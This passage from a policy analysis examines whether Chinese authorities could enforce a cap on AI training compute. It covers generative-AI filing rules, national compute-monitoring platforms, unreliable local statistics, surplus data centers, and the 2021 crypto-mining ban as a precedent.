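The 2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the latest totals come from CAC. CAC completed 133 filings in September and October 2026, more than two a day. At that pace, examiners probably cannot study every model in depth. Only one existing service changed its filing in those two months. Developers update their models far more often, so most updates are apparently released without a new examination, unless companies file the new versions as new services.

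The register is organized around products and their uses. According to a headline in 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), Apple completed a filing in November to add iPads and laptops to its AI service. CAC can evidently make even a large foreign company file each new use if it wants Chinese customers.

### What a company can do without filing

Article 2 of the interim measures exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A developer can therefore train a model of any size, which is the activity a compute cap is meant to control, and use it for its own research without ever filing it. It could also sell access only to foreigners through a programming interface, and neither the interim measures nor the proposed export controls would apply.

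The interim measures do not mention downloadable, or open-weight, models. Article 22 counts access through a programming interface as a service, but it is unclear whether putting a file online is one too. On a narrow reading, only companies that run the model for the Chinese public have to file, so a developer can publish the weights without filing. The export proposal does cover open release, but the commerce ministry's spokesperson promised automatic licenses for it, with almost immediate approval.

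Military systems are exempt in practice because the armed forces do not offer them to the public, and the measures contain no separate procedure for them. In a state-backed violation, a laboratory could train a model for the army without going through the filing system.

The published rules do not require providers to disclose how much compute they used, although the application form for large models reportedly asks about training hardware. Officials could also estimate the compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six, a rule of thumb for training operations. The filing gives the number of parameters, and the Chinese text of Article 19 lets inspectors ask for the size of the training data.

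Examiners would have to take the model's architecture into account because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 32 billion at a time would need about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. An examiner who counted the full trillion would get 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 31 times too much, and might accuse a company of exceeding the cap when it had stayed well below it.

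A careful estimate could expose a company that broke the cap and then launched the model in China. But the estimate would come too late to stop the training run. A company that kept the model in-house would not have to give officials the numbers.

### Enforcement against AI products

CAC often enforces its rules through campaigns, short and intense drives ordered from the top. Merits & Tree reports that in the first phase of a 2026 campaign against the misuse of AI applications, CAC acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information. The number of products is more than six times the number of entries on both registers in October. Either many products operate without the filing they need, or the campaign counted many small tools that do not need one.

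Enforcement is selective. The 2026 campaign dealt with consumer products and illegal content, and a February bulletin from Merits & Tree lists another drive against false information without AI labels. Neither involved the size of a training run, which no rule limits. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang has argued that Beijing is deliberately lenient toward AI developers because it wants the industry to grow.

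The filing system does not seem to have held back the leading companies much. Baidu opened its Ernie Bot chatbot to the public 16 days after the interim measures took effect, according to Hogue-Spears in *China's “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*. Even if officials suspended a chatbot, its developer could keep training the next model.

### How a training license would differ

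A training license would require permission before a run starts. To get there from the present system, lawmakers would have to change almost every part of it:

| | Filing a service today | Licensing a training run |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Offering the mainland public a service that can influence opinion | Planning a run above a set number of FLOP |
| When officials learn of the model | After training | Before training |
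| Who has to apply | Companies with a public product | Anyone with enough chips, including laboratories with no product |
| Main information | Training data, architecture, size and content tests | Planned FLOP, chips, location and dates |
| Effect of a refusal | The company cannot launch the service | The company cannot start the run |

CAC could not create a new license by rewriting its own measures, because China's Administrative Licensing Law does not allow a ministry's rules to do so. A new license takes a law or action by the State Council, the country's cabinet. Article 23 of the interim measures reflects this division by requiring providers to obtain a permit where laws or administrative regulations call for one.

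A national AI law would be a better place for a training license than the State Council's regulation on internet information services, which dates from 2000 and is already being revised. CAC published a new draft in July 2026. Under the draft, nobody could offer an internet information service without approval from the telecom regulator, CCTV News reports. A new section covers AI services and, according to 第一财经, calls for a stronger response to major AI safety risks. The State Council could add a training license to this regulation, but the draft's second article limits it to internet information services and their supervision, and a training run in a private data center is not a service to anyone.

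The law would also have to remove the exemption for internal research and give officials the power to suspend a run. If the exemption stayed, a developer could avoid the license by calling every large run research, which would be hard to dispute until the developer released a product.

### Whether Beijing is likely to extend the rules

Hogue-Spears, an independent researcher, thinks Beijing could add tests for dangerous capabilities with little legal difficulty. The government already decides what evidence a company must submit before launch, so it could ask for evidence about cyberattacks and autonomous behavior as well as political content. It could also require a new review after retraining and restrict who may use the most capable models. China's nonbinding AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, already lists loss of control as a risk and recommends circuit breakers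 under human authority.

Officials are preparing some of the necessary tools. Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) reports that they have begun building a safety benchmark for large models, although the risks it covers include data leaks and false answers. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) describes planned standards that would start at the development stage, as well as plans for legislation on data, computing power and algorithms. These plans are the best evidence that Beijing might regulate training directly, but the reports give no timetable, and a law on computing power could just as well be meant to expand it.

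The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work toward an AI law, as DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) notes. In July 2026, the NDRC was still talking about speeding up the drafting. A training license would slow down the developers that the NDRC's data-center program is meant to serve.

Even Hogue-Spears, who expects Beijing to tighten its rules, sees little evidence of a halt. He expects China to keep developing more capable models while narrowing who can use them. That would fit the record so far, since CAC has added new kinds of products to the filing system and left internal research alone. Beijing therefore seems much more likely to require capability tests before public release than a license for training. It could adopt such tests to protect its own networks, but it would probably require permission for training only after a serious accident or a foreign agreement.

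## What the central government knows about computing in China

Officials could enforce a training license only if they could detect training runs that nobody had applied for. The central government knows a good deal about where China's data centers are, less about the chips inside them, and very little about what the chips are doing, which is what it would most need to know to enforce a compute cap.

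### The national monitoring systems

In September 2026, MIIT announced that it had achieved coordinated monitoring of computing across the country, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). It does this through the national service platform, which also sells computing to businesses. CCTV News reported that the platform was connecting with all 31 provincial-level regions and had gathered billions of monitoring records. He Baohong, chief engineer of the state research institute 中国信通院, said officials could now establish how much computing the country has and watch how it runs.

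People's Daily described the same announcement more cautiously. It listed slow monitoring and an unclear picture of actual resources among China's current problems, and said the automated system was still under construction. The number of records is weak evidence of how many chips the system covers. If 2.2 million chips each sent one reading an hour, they would produce about 19 billion records a year, so "billions" could mean a few months of data from most of the country's chips or years of data from a few of them.

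The National Data Administration has a separate system, the test platform at Peng Cheng Laboratory. It covers the ten hub clusters and some computing elsewhere, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China Steps up Efforts to Build Integrated Nationwide Computing Power Network* (2026). Deng Qing, a director at the laboratory, calls it the "eyes" of the network. The administration publishes how much computing the platform can monitor. The March figures below come from CGTN (2026) and the July figures from 高 and 向 (2026), in *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS*.

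| | End of March 2026 | End of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National AI capacity | 1,880 EFLOPS | 2,450 EFLOPS |
| Within the monitoring system | 1,370 EFLOPS | 1,450 EFLOPS |
| Outside it | 510 EFLOPS | 1,000 EFLOPS |
| Share monitored | about 72 percent | about 59 percent |

Capacity grew by 570 EFLOPS in four months, but monitored capacity grew by only 80. Unmonitored capacity now equals a hundred of the 10-EFLOPS clusters in the earlier example. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power as digital integration* (2026) puts the total at 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, so capacity rose by more than half in seven months.

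Some of the unmonitored computing is in the areas where China concentrates its capacity. 高 and 向 report that the hubs and the three zones for coordinating computing with electricity hold over 85 percent of national capacity, or about 2,080 EFLOPS. Even if every monitored chip were in those areas, more than 600 EFLOPS there would be unmonitored.

The two agencies also give different totals. MIIT counted 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June, while Hu Jianbo, director of the National Institute of Data Development, gave 2,400 for the same date (Internet Info Agency, 2026). They may be using different definitions or levels of precision. The 215-EFLOPS gap is more than twenty times the size of a 10-EFLOPS cluster, so checking the totals would not reveal an undeclared cluster of that size.

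### What data centers have to report

The government has companies register even small computing centers but requires little proof of what they report. For MIIT's 2024 survey, 上海市经济信息化委 (2025) instructed companies to register every computing center with more than 100 standard racks in the national platform's database. At 2.5 kilowatts per rack, 100 racks have enough power for about 180 H100s, so the threshold is low enough to include any site that matters for a cap. The notice, dated January 6, gave companies until January 13. It names no penalty and describes no check on the entries.

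MIIT has more influence over companies that sell computing, because they need a telecom license. A company that runs its own chips for its own research generally does not need one.

Joining the interconnection nodes, which assign identifiers to computing resources, is closer to a commercial choice. Under MIIT's action plan, an identifier records a resource's owner, industry, location, type and specification. The resource can be a pool of physical chips, a virtual machine or a programming interface, so the identifier works more like a product code than a serial number. According to MIIT's construction scheme, the nodes also collect data on the activity of suppliers, platforms and applications and pass it to the national node. The identifiers in NDRC's *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* (2025) are a separate set for data catalogs and would not help officials trace chips.

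Some cities ask for much more. Xiamen's November 2025 technical specification for its computing platform sets out daily reports in which a data center lists each chip's brand, model and rated performance. The center also names its customers, states how much computing each one rents, and separates Nvidia chips from Chinese ones. It uploads the contracts and, for each customer, sends 24 hourly readings of how busy the chips, memory and network connections are.

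An analyst with this data could pick out a likely training run by looking for thousands of chips running near full load, day and night, for weeks, with heavy network traffic. The contract form would be little help in confirming it, because the form's 13 codes for the purpose of the computing cover uses such as transport, agriculture and "smart ocean" but not training a model.

The center also produces all of the data itself. It signs each report digitally, which proves who sent it and that nobody altered it on the way, but a false reading with a valid signature would still be accepted. The specification applies to one city and labels every reporting pool "public", so it seems to leave out private clusters. Nothing published about the national systems shows that they receive the same detail.

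### How well officials know each part

The following grades are rough, and they describe routine knowledge, not what an investigation could turn up.

| Subject | Best sources | How well officials know it |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Land, energy and grid records; satellite images | Well |
| Chips | Registration, sales and customs records | Fairly well for large legal purchases, poorly for resold or smuggled chips |
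| Utilization | Reports from data centers | Patchily, and with conflicting definitions |
| Customers | Rental contracts, tax invoices, carriers' accounts | Fairly well, except behind resellers |
| Purpose of a job | Customers' descriptions; companies' own records | Poorly |

The central government can easily find data center buildings. In June 2026, more than 30 data centers were under construction within three kilometers of each other in Horinger, near Hohhot, Xinwen Lianbo reported. From outside, though, they look much alike.

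The telecom carriers know who rents their machines, and they can measure traffic on the lines they lease to others. Those measurements would reveal little about a training run at a single site, where nearly all the traffic stays inside the building. But if a run is split between two sites, the machines have to exchange updates constantly, and a carrier should notice weeks of heavy, steady traffic between the sites, even if it is encrypted.

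Officials also don't need equally good information about every computing center. In a November 2025 report, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology said that training a large foundation model from scratch takes a cluster of about 10,000 high-end chips, while much smaller centers can adapt a model or run it. If each such cluster had a capacity of 10 EFLOPS, China's entire AI capacity in July would make at most 245 of them. Knowing those clusters well would help a regulator more than hourly readings from every city, as long as somebody also watched for companies combining smaller sites.

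### Computing outside the records

Private clusters are probably the largest gap in the central government's knowledge. Officials can learn roughly how big they are, since the companies need a lot of electricity and have had to explain their requests for H200s. Officials have no comparable source for how the chips are then used, because a developer that uses its own chips has no rental contract to upload and no outside supplier who could report the job.

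Owners of smuggled chips have a reason to stay out of the records, and would avoid a form like Xiamen's, which asks for the brand and model of every chip. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That would be enough for fourteen clusters of 10,000. Officials may still know about chips that are missing from the records. Smuggling Nvidia chips breaks American law, so a Chinese official who knows about them may prefer not to write it down.

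Computing that Chinese companies rent abroad does not appear in domestic reports because foreign data centers have no duty to file them. Beijing could look for the payments, since Chinese companies need a bank's help to move money out of the country. Payments that a subsidiary in Singapore makes from its own revenue would be harder to spot.

Only the civilian agencies lack information about military sites. The armed forces presumably know what they own, and Xi, who chairs the Central Military Commission, can ask them. This division would be useful in a state-backed violation, because an NDRC official could truthfully say that the agency knew of no forbidden run.

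### How far to trust local figures

Much of what the central government knows about computing comes from local governments, which have a record of telling it what it wants to hear. In January 2018, Inner Mongolia, now a computing hub, admitted overstating its 2016 industrial output by 290 billion yuan, about 40 percent of the reported total.

Researchers have measured the problem by comparing the figures officials are judged on with others that are harder to fake. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen, Hsieh and Song, 2019) used value-added tax data to re-estimate output. It found that national statisticians had been cutting local totals by an average of about 5 percent of GDP, but that after 2008 the cuts were too small, and official figures overstated national growth by nearly two percentage points a year. *Juking the Stats?* (Wallace, 2016) compared provinces'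 reported growth with their electricity figures. The gap widened in years when provincial leaders changed, which is when good figures most help an official's career.

Those studies are about economic output, but cities that want to look successful have a similar incentive to overstate their computing capacity and utilization. MIIT wants national AI capacity to reach 9,800 EFLOPS by the end of 2030, according to China Daily, and cities have their own targets.

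A cap would turn the incentive around. A city protecting a violator would report fewer chips and less activity, so an official used to marking local figures down would be correcting in the wrong direction. Air pollution is the better comparison here, because cities wanted that number to be low. Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, tested whether cities' daily readings bunched suspiciously just below the limit for a "blue-sky day", and found that about half of the cities had reported dubious data. When the government later automated the monitors, reported levels of coarse particles jumped by 35 percent and stayed there, as Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu (2022) showed in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*

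Automatic monitoring can greatly reduce false reporting, but it did not eliminate it. In Xi'an, environmental officials stuffed cotton into the air intakes of air pollution monitors to filter out the dirt, and a court convicted them in 2017. The computing platforms are easier to fool than those monitors because the sensor is software that the data center runs itself.

Beijing does check the statistics that local officials report. In May 2026, teams from the National Bureau of Statistics spent about 13 days in Xinjiang, inviting people to report statistical violations, according to China Information News. Such visits make it riskier for a local official to invent output figures, but finding a hidden training run would take inspectors who can read a computing cluster's job records.

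### A city reports 10,000 chips

If a city tells the central government that its data center has 10,000 H100-class chips at 60 percent utilization, the 60 percent could mean at least three things. It could mean that 60 percent of the racks are in use, which is how Beijing's city government defined a data center's utilization in 2022. It could mean that 60 percent of the chips are leased to customers, which is what Xiamen's headline figure measures. Or it could mean that the chips are busy 60 percent of the time, which is probably what an engineer would mean.

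Leased chips may be used very little. Fang Lei, the cloud company chairman who opposed official allocation of computing, told China Securities Journal that, apart from developers of foundation models, most customers rarely use more than 20 percent of their GPU capacity on a single application. He compared this to hiring a car for a month and driving it for two or three days. Fang sells computing by the amount used, so the comparison suits his business, but his account is useful as a low estimate of how much customers use leased chips.

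Assuming, as before, that a busy chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, the city's report is compatible with all of these:

| What "60 percent" describes | What the chips are doing | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Racks in use | All 10,000 chips are busy | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Chips leased | 6,000 chips are busy all the time | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Chips leased | 6,000 chips are busy a fifth of the time | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
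| Time the chips are busy | All 10,000 are busy 60 percent of the time | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |

The highest figure is about eight times the lowest. Under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, the same report could come from a site that had used three times the limit or from one that could not have reached it.

A central official can confirm the building without asking the city. The chips would draw about 14 megawatts at full load, so the province should have an energy review on file, and the grid company's meter readings put an upper limit on how much the chips were used. Tax records help confirm that the chips were bought. The seller of a server issues a value-added tax invoice, which the buyer uses to claim a deduction, so a city that invented a purchase would need a seller willing to commit fraud. The invoices would not show that the center had resold 3,000 of the chips a year later, so someone would have to count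 the chips on site.

The official can confirm the leases by checking customers' payments, at least until reaching a reseller. But even genuine leases can mislead. If the city tells one of its own companies to rent 6,000 chips and leave them idle, the contract and the payment are both real, and every check of the paperwork will confirm the 60 percent.

Officials have almost nothing to compare when they check the purpose of a computing job, because every report relies on the customer's description. The customer describes the job to the data center, which passes a code to the city, and the city sends a summary to Beijing. If the customer called a training run "smart healthcare", all three reports would agree. Inspectors who arrived during the run could examine the software and the job records, but if they came a month after it ended, they would depend on what the company had kept.

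## Local overbuilding of AI data centers

Many cities have built more computing than they can fill, which gives them a reason to make their data centers look busy. Central officials were trying to reduce the number of empty racks as early as 2022, and Xi complained in 2025, but construction continued. Beijing also wanted more computing, so building more was not clearly disobedience.

### Why cities build more than they need

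A principal-agent problem arises when someone who acts on another's behalf has different aims and is hard to supervise. Here Beijing is the principal, and mayors and governors are its agents. Beijing wants computing power that Chinese companies can use and foreign governments cannot cut off. *全国500座智算中心* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, argues that local officials turn this goal into a building they can show their superiors. Their superiors count investment, racks and petaflops, while customers care about reliability and the cost of each hour of computing, so a center can impress senior officials and be useless to customers.

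Officials also tend to leave their posts before the losses appear. Suppose a mayor builds a 1.5 billion yuan center that loses 100 million a year for ten years, and leaves for a better job two years after it opens. (The losses and dates are invented, but Dong'e, a county in Shandong, did plan a center of that size.) The mayor takes credit for the whole investment but answers for at most 200 million yuan of the losses, and the successor inherits the other 800 million.

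An AI data center can be useful to a city even without customers. According to *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (心智观察所, 2026), a local state-owned company can put the center on its balance sheet, borrow against it and use it to attract other investors. A project manager at a server supplier told Reuters that investors and local governments built without considering real demand because they expected government bodies and state firms to buy the computing power (Malay Mail, 2025).

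Other cities have the same incentives, so they choose the same industries. Of China's 293 prefecture-level cities, 119 named AI in their current five-year plans, according to Huxiu. Eastern cities also have little reason to leave data centers to the west, because without a sharing arrangement, a city that sends a data center west gives up the GDP and tax revenue it would generate. In 2022, Wang Jiandong, a planning official at the State Information Center, told China Securities Journal that eastern and western cities should share both.

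### Compute vouchers

Besides offering builders cheap land and tax breaks, cities subsidize demand with compute vouchers, which cover part of what a company spends on renting computing power. *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun 2026) gives the terms in several cities. Yizhuang, a development zone in Beijing, budgets 100 million yuan a year and repays 30 percent of a company's bill, or 40 percent if the company uses Chinese chips. Each company can receive up to 20 million yuan, so five large customers could use up the year's budget. Hangzhou budgets 250 million yuan a year. Shenzhen gave nearly 200 million yuan to about 40 companies in March 2025.

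Poorer cities also offer subsidies. Hohhot sets aside 50 million yuan a year for vouchers, 廉 reports. Jiujiang, in the inland province of Jiangxi, subsidizes both computing and electricity and has already invested more than half of its 2 billion yuan industrial fund, according to China Information News. The Strategist argues that vouchers have made the eastern provinces more attractive to data centers, which works against the national program to move them west.

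Vouchers could give officials some information for enforcing a compute cap, because a company has to show its spending before it can claim the money. They would not provide information about developers that own their chips.

### How much of the capacity stood idle

A 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review reported that China had announced more than 500 AI data-center projects in 2023 and 2024 and completed at least 150 by the end of 2024. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* attributes these counts to state-affiliated sources. According to AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025), the investigation also repeated claims in Chinese media that up to 80 percent of the newly built computing capacity was unused.

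The 80 percent figure originally referred to new computing capacity, but a later version covers all of China's data centers. According to 心智观察所, a JPMorgan report mentioned an estimate that up to 80 percent of the country's data centers might be idle, which would include ordinary ones that host websites and company records. Neither version has a published method.

| Estimate | Period | What it describes | Source |
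|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 80 percent unused | Early 2025 | Newly built computing | Unnamed Chinese media |
| 20 to 30 percent used | Mid-2025 | Data centers generally | Four unnamed Reuters sources |
| About 30 percent used | Cited in mid-2026 | Average for AI data centers | Research institute of Inspur, a server maker |
| 36.8 percent used | 2025 | Hours of chip time | 中国信通院, a state research institute |

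The last estimate is the most useful because it covers both supply and use. Huxiu reports that Chinese AI centers supplied about 3.8 billion chip-hours in 2025 and customers used 1.4 billion. But 434,000 chips running all year could supply 3.8 billion chip-hours, and China had far more than that. According to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (中国信通院), the country had 788 EFLOPS of 16-bit AI computing capacity in mid-2025, which is equivalent to roughly 790,000 H100s, or more chips if many were weaker. The estimate therefore seems to leave out much of the country's computing, possibly including the private clusters that are most likely to be busy.

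Usage varies widely between sites. 心智观察所 cites a Science and Technology Daily report on a center with about 1,000 chips in a western city. Less than half of its racks were in use, and the installed servers were less than 30 percent busy, so the center was using under 15 percent of its potential capacity. It cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run. By contrast, 中国信通院 describes a small center in Lichuan, in the mountains of Hubei, that was over 80 percent full within three months of opening. The institute presents Lichuan as a model case, so it is not typical, but it shows that a center in a remote county can find customers.

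The owners of many of the empty centers had expected to rent clusters to companies training large models, but Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* reports that only about 10 percent of the 144 companies that registered models in 2024 were still investing in large-scale training. The others increasingly adapted existing models, which takes smaller clusters, or ran them for users, which works best in centers near those users.

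Demand has grown a lot since then. Alibaba's chief executive said in 2026 that almost no chips in its cloud servers were idle, according to Huxiu. In Yicai Global's November article *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, a Tencent cloud executive says demand is growing three times faster than supply. Both companies sell computing and benefit from talk of a shortage, but Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) also found a shortage of AI capacity, alongside high vacancy. They tracked more than 1,000 facilities building by building for *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, and they reject the common assumption that China's data centers are simply empty.

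The surplus is now mainly in weaker and badly matched equipment. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) attributes the idle lower-tier machines to incompatible software and poor scheduling. A city cannot fix this by finding more customers, because a company short of Nvidia chips may have no use for chips that run different software.

### How Beijing responded

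Beijing first encouraged the boom and later tried to control it. In 2023, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* called for expanding computing and set yearly targets. By April 2024, according to Pan's *Tech war*, a director at the State Information Center was warning that many places were building to suit equipment sellers, and that building too much too early might create a glut.

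In their 2024 special action plan for data centers, the NDRC and its partner agencies called for at least 60 percent of the country's racks to be in use by the end of 2025. The plan restricted large new sites in cities where data centers were mostly empty. It also encouraged cities to merge small, inefficient sites and to link new capacity to the closure of old capacity.

In the official text, the 60 percent rule is a national average for racks, so busy sites in Shanghai can make up for empty ones in Gansu. Because a full rack can hold idle chips, the estimates of 20 to 37 percent do not show whether China met the target. News reports have made the rule sound stricter than it is. The Strategist applies it to every data center, and Sixth Tone describes it as a goal of getting 60 percent of data centers online.

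In 2025, the NDRC assessed data centers nationwide, tightened scrutiny of projects planned after March 20 and barred local governments from taking part in small computing projects. One person familiar with the policy told Reuters that new projects would need a purchase agreement for their computing and a minimum utilization rate. Such a rule would directly address the principal-agent problem, because a mayor would have to find a customer before getting credit for a data center. However, a city could get around the rule by having a company it owns sign the purchase agreement.

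The assessment also shows how little the central government knew three years after the building boom began, when it was still collecting basic facts about the data centers. According to Shanghai's notice on the survey, companies had to report their sites' investment, rack use, number of chips and share of Chinese chips as of March 31, 2025.

At a national conference on cities that July, Xi complained that local governments always proposed the same projects in AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles, but he did not order any province to stop. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked, in a speech quoted by the *People's Daily* and reported in Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025). The Strategist adds that he warned against officials who make reckless investments and leave before the debts come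 due.

### Whether construction slowed

Reuters found that more than 100 data center projects were cancelled in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in all of 2023. The NDRC's March 2025 restrictions cannot explain all of these cancellations, because the count starts more than a year earlier. Reuters saw the cancellations as a sign that local governments were worried about their returns.

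State procurement for AI data centers rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, and had reached 12.4 billion for 2025 by late July. Most of the 2025 money went to Xinjiang, which is not one of the eight hub regions. This suggests that the hub program did not firmly limit where centers could be built.

Local governments also kept backing data centers after Xi's rebuke. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that a year later, officials announced a 100 billion yuan computing park on a barren island in Shatian, a town in the southern city of Dongguan. Jiashan, a county near Shanghai, opened the first half of a 5 billion yuan center with 15 EFLOPS of computing power. Jiashan's center fits national policy because it is inside one of the approved hub clusters. Shatian is outside the Guangdong hub's cluster at Shaoguan, so it is the better example of local ambition, although the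 announcement doesn't commit anyone to finishing the park.

The total number of AI centers is still rising. Huxiu, citing the National Data Administration, says that China had more than 500 in use in June 2026 and nearly 400 more planned or under construction. New projects are also getting bigger. In July 2026, Qingyang and Jinan each started a project designed for 100,000 chips. The NDRC's ban on small local projects may have contributed to the increase in size, but larger models and competition for prestige would have the same effect.

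China has been consolidating data centers mainly by connecting sites rather than closing them, and the national computing network is meant to sell their spare capacity. Market pressure has closed or stalled other sites. Huxiu describes a computing project in Guangzhou that halted in early 2026 after its money ran out. Such failures can reduce waste without action by planners, but they are not evidence of whether local officials would obey an order.

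### Inner Mongolia's 731 billion yuan plan

In May 2026, ten months after Xi's rebuke, Inner Mongolia had plans to invest 731.1 billion yuan in computing. Projects already in operation made up only 7.46 percent of that sum, or about 55 billion yuan. Expansion on this scale looks at first like defiance, and Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026) raises the question of whether it conflicts with Beijing's repeated warnings against wasteful building.

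If each yuan bought as much computing as before, the region's capacity would grow from 277 to about 3,700 EFLOPS, 1.5 times what the whole country had in mid-2026. Individual cities have similar ambitions. 廉 reports that Hohhot wants to go from 125 to 400 EFLOPS by the end of 2026, even though it still needs to make better use of its existing computing.

But the 7.46 percent figure compares finished projects with planned ones, so it doesn't measure utilization. It would be low early in any long building program, even if every existing chip were busy. Customers are also arriving. Huxiu associates companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Apple with Ulanqab (in Inner Mongolia), Qingyang and Zhongwei, three of the leading inland computing cities.

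The central government also seems to want much of this construction. The investment figure became public during a visit by Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who toured data centers in the region and urged faster progress with Chinese chips and software. iChongqing reports he also called for stronger central planning, which suggests he wanted to make the expansion more orderly rather than smaller. Inner Mongolia is one of the designated hubs, and Ma notes that the largest clusters are in regions with a lot of wind and solar power for data centers to absorb.

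Inner Mongolia's plan would be a real test of central control if Beijing ordered the region to cut it and the region kept building. If half of the new buildings stayed empty or were never finished, the cause could be a chip shortage rather than central control. Huxiu estimates that SMIC can make about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026, while demand for Chinese AI chips is at least 4.2 million.

### Unable to restrain, or unwilling?

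One interpretation of the boom is that the central government cannot restrain local governments. Central officials identified the problem early, wrote rules against it and surveyed the industry, and Xi Jinping complained in public, but towns kept announcing huge projects. Beijing had a strong financial reason to stop the building, because the costs fall largely on local state-owned companies that are already deep in debt. If it could not prevent visible, loss-making construction, it might find it even harder to stop a profitable training run that a city wanted to hide.

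The other reading is that Beijing accepted the waste in order to get capacity quickly. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the RAND Corporation, suggested that Beijing may see underused centers as "a necessary evil" on the way to long-term capability. Even half-empty centers bought Chinese chips, which gave the chipmakers experience. Ma suggests that China's big technology companies have spent less than their American rivals partly because they rely heavily on state-backed data centers. In January 2026, eight ministries endorsed compute vouchers in a national guideline, which suggests that Beijing was not trying to discourage cities from competing with subsidies.

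Local officials may even have been too obedient. Sun compares the subsidy race to the pandemic, when local governments went far beyond what Beijing had initially required. When the leadership clearly signals what it wants, officials can overdo it. A mayor who heard both that AI was a national priority and that some data centers were wasteful could reasonably act on the first message.

The second reading fits the evidence better. Central rules discouraged certain projects but never capped total capacity, and national targets encouraged growth throughout. The episode therefore provides little evidence of how cities would respond to a firm ban with penalties, which Beijing has tried in other fields, including cryptocurrency mining.

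The overbuilding shows that soft rules do poorly against strong incentives. Under a compute cap, Beijing would probably still want more data centers for ordinary AI services, so cities would again be told both to build and to hold back. If their leaders' careers depended on how many EFLOPS they added and not on compliance with the cap, many would not look closely at how the chips were used. Beijing would have to hold officials responsible for hidden violations even after they were promoted to another city, as Xi's complaint about reckless investors implies.

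### Why a surplus site differs from a hidden training run

Local governments invite reporters to their data centers, apply for subsidies and include the capacity in their reports, so the central government can see the overbuilding. A forbidden training run would be secret, so Beijing's failure to prevent overbuilding does not show how well it would detect such a run.

Hundreds of cities took part in the boom, but China had only 42 clusters of at least 10,000 chips, according to MIIT figures cited by 心智观察所. Most surplus centers are too small to matter on their own. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, 1,000 H100-class chips would need almost three years for a run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With slow connections, the run would take longer still. 心智观察所 notes that a poorly connected cluster of 1,000 chips can be less effective than a well-tuned one of 200.

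A developer might try to combine several surplus data centers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (中国信通院) reports that China Unicom trained a model across sites 300 kilometers apart with at least 95 percent of the efficiency of a single cluster. But China Unicom controlled the network and used advanced equipment. A company trying to hide its work would have to connect centers with different owners and often incompatible chips, and every operator would have to either cooperate or not know what the company was doing.

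Idle centers could still help a violator in smaller ways. An operator that is losing money has a reason to accept a large customer without asking what the job is. TechSpot describes struggling projects that were trying to get rid of surplus GPUs, which a developer could buy secondhand and assemble into a cluster that does not appear in the manufacturers' sales records. Officials enforcing a cap would need to track the equipment when a center failed, even if the center could never have done a forbidden run.

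## Two earlier bans: cryptocurrency mining and CFC-11

Unlike the data-center surplus, two other cases tested a firm ban. In 2021, the central government banned cryptocurrency mining, a use of computing, nationwide. China had also agreed under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, to stop making the gas CFC-11, but some factories apparently kept producing it in secret. In both cases, people outside China could estimate compliance without relying on Chinese figures.

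### How Beijing banned mining

Bitcoin miners use specialized machines to guess numbers, trillions of times a second. Whoever first finds a valid number adds the next block of transactions to a public ledger and earns new bitcoins. Analysts measure the guessing speed, or hashrate, in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a quintillion guesses. The machines cannot train AI models, but a large mine needs much the same buildings, cooling and cheap power as an AI data center. China hosted almost half of the world's bitcoin mining in April 2021, partly because some local governments had offered miners tax breaks and discounted electricity.

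A committee of the State Council called for a crackdown that May. Inner Mongolia, Qinghai and Yunnan acted first. In June, Sichuan, which has abundant hydropower, identified 26 suspected mining projects and promised to close any that it confirmed, according to China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021).

The NDRC and ten other national bodies followed with a nationwide notice in September. It made the central government responsible for coordination, provinces for results, and cities and counties for finding and closing the mines. The notice banned new mines immediately and gave existing ones time to wind down. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) reports that power companies could no longer supply miners, and that Beijing would consider success in banning new mines when it assessed how well local governments saved energy.

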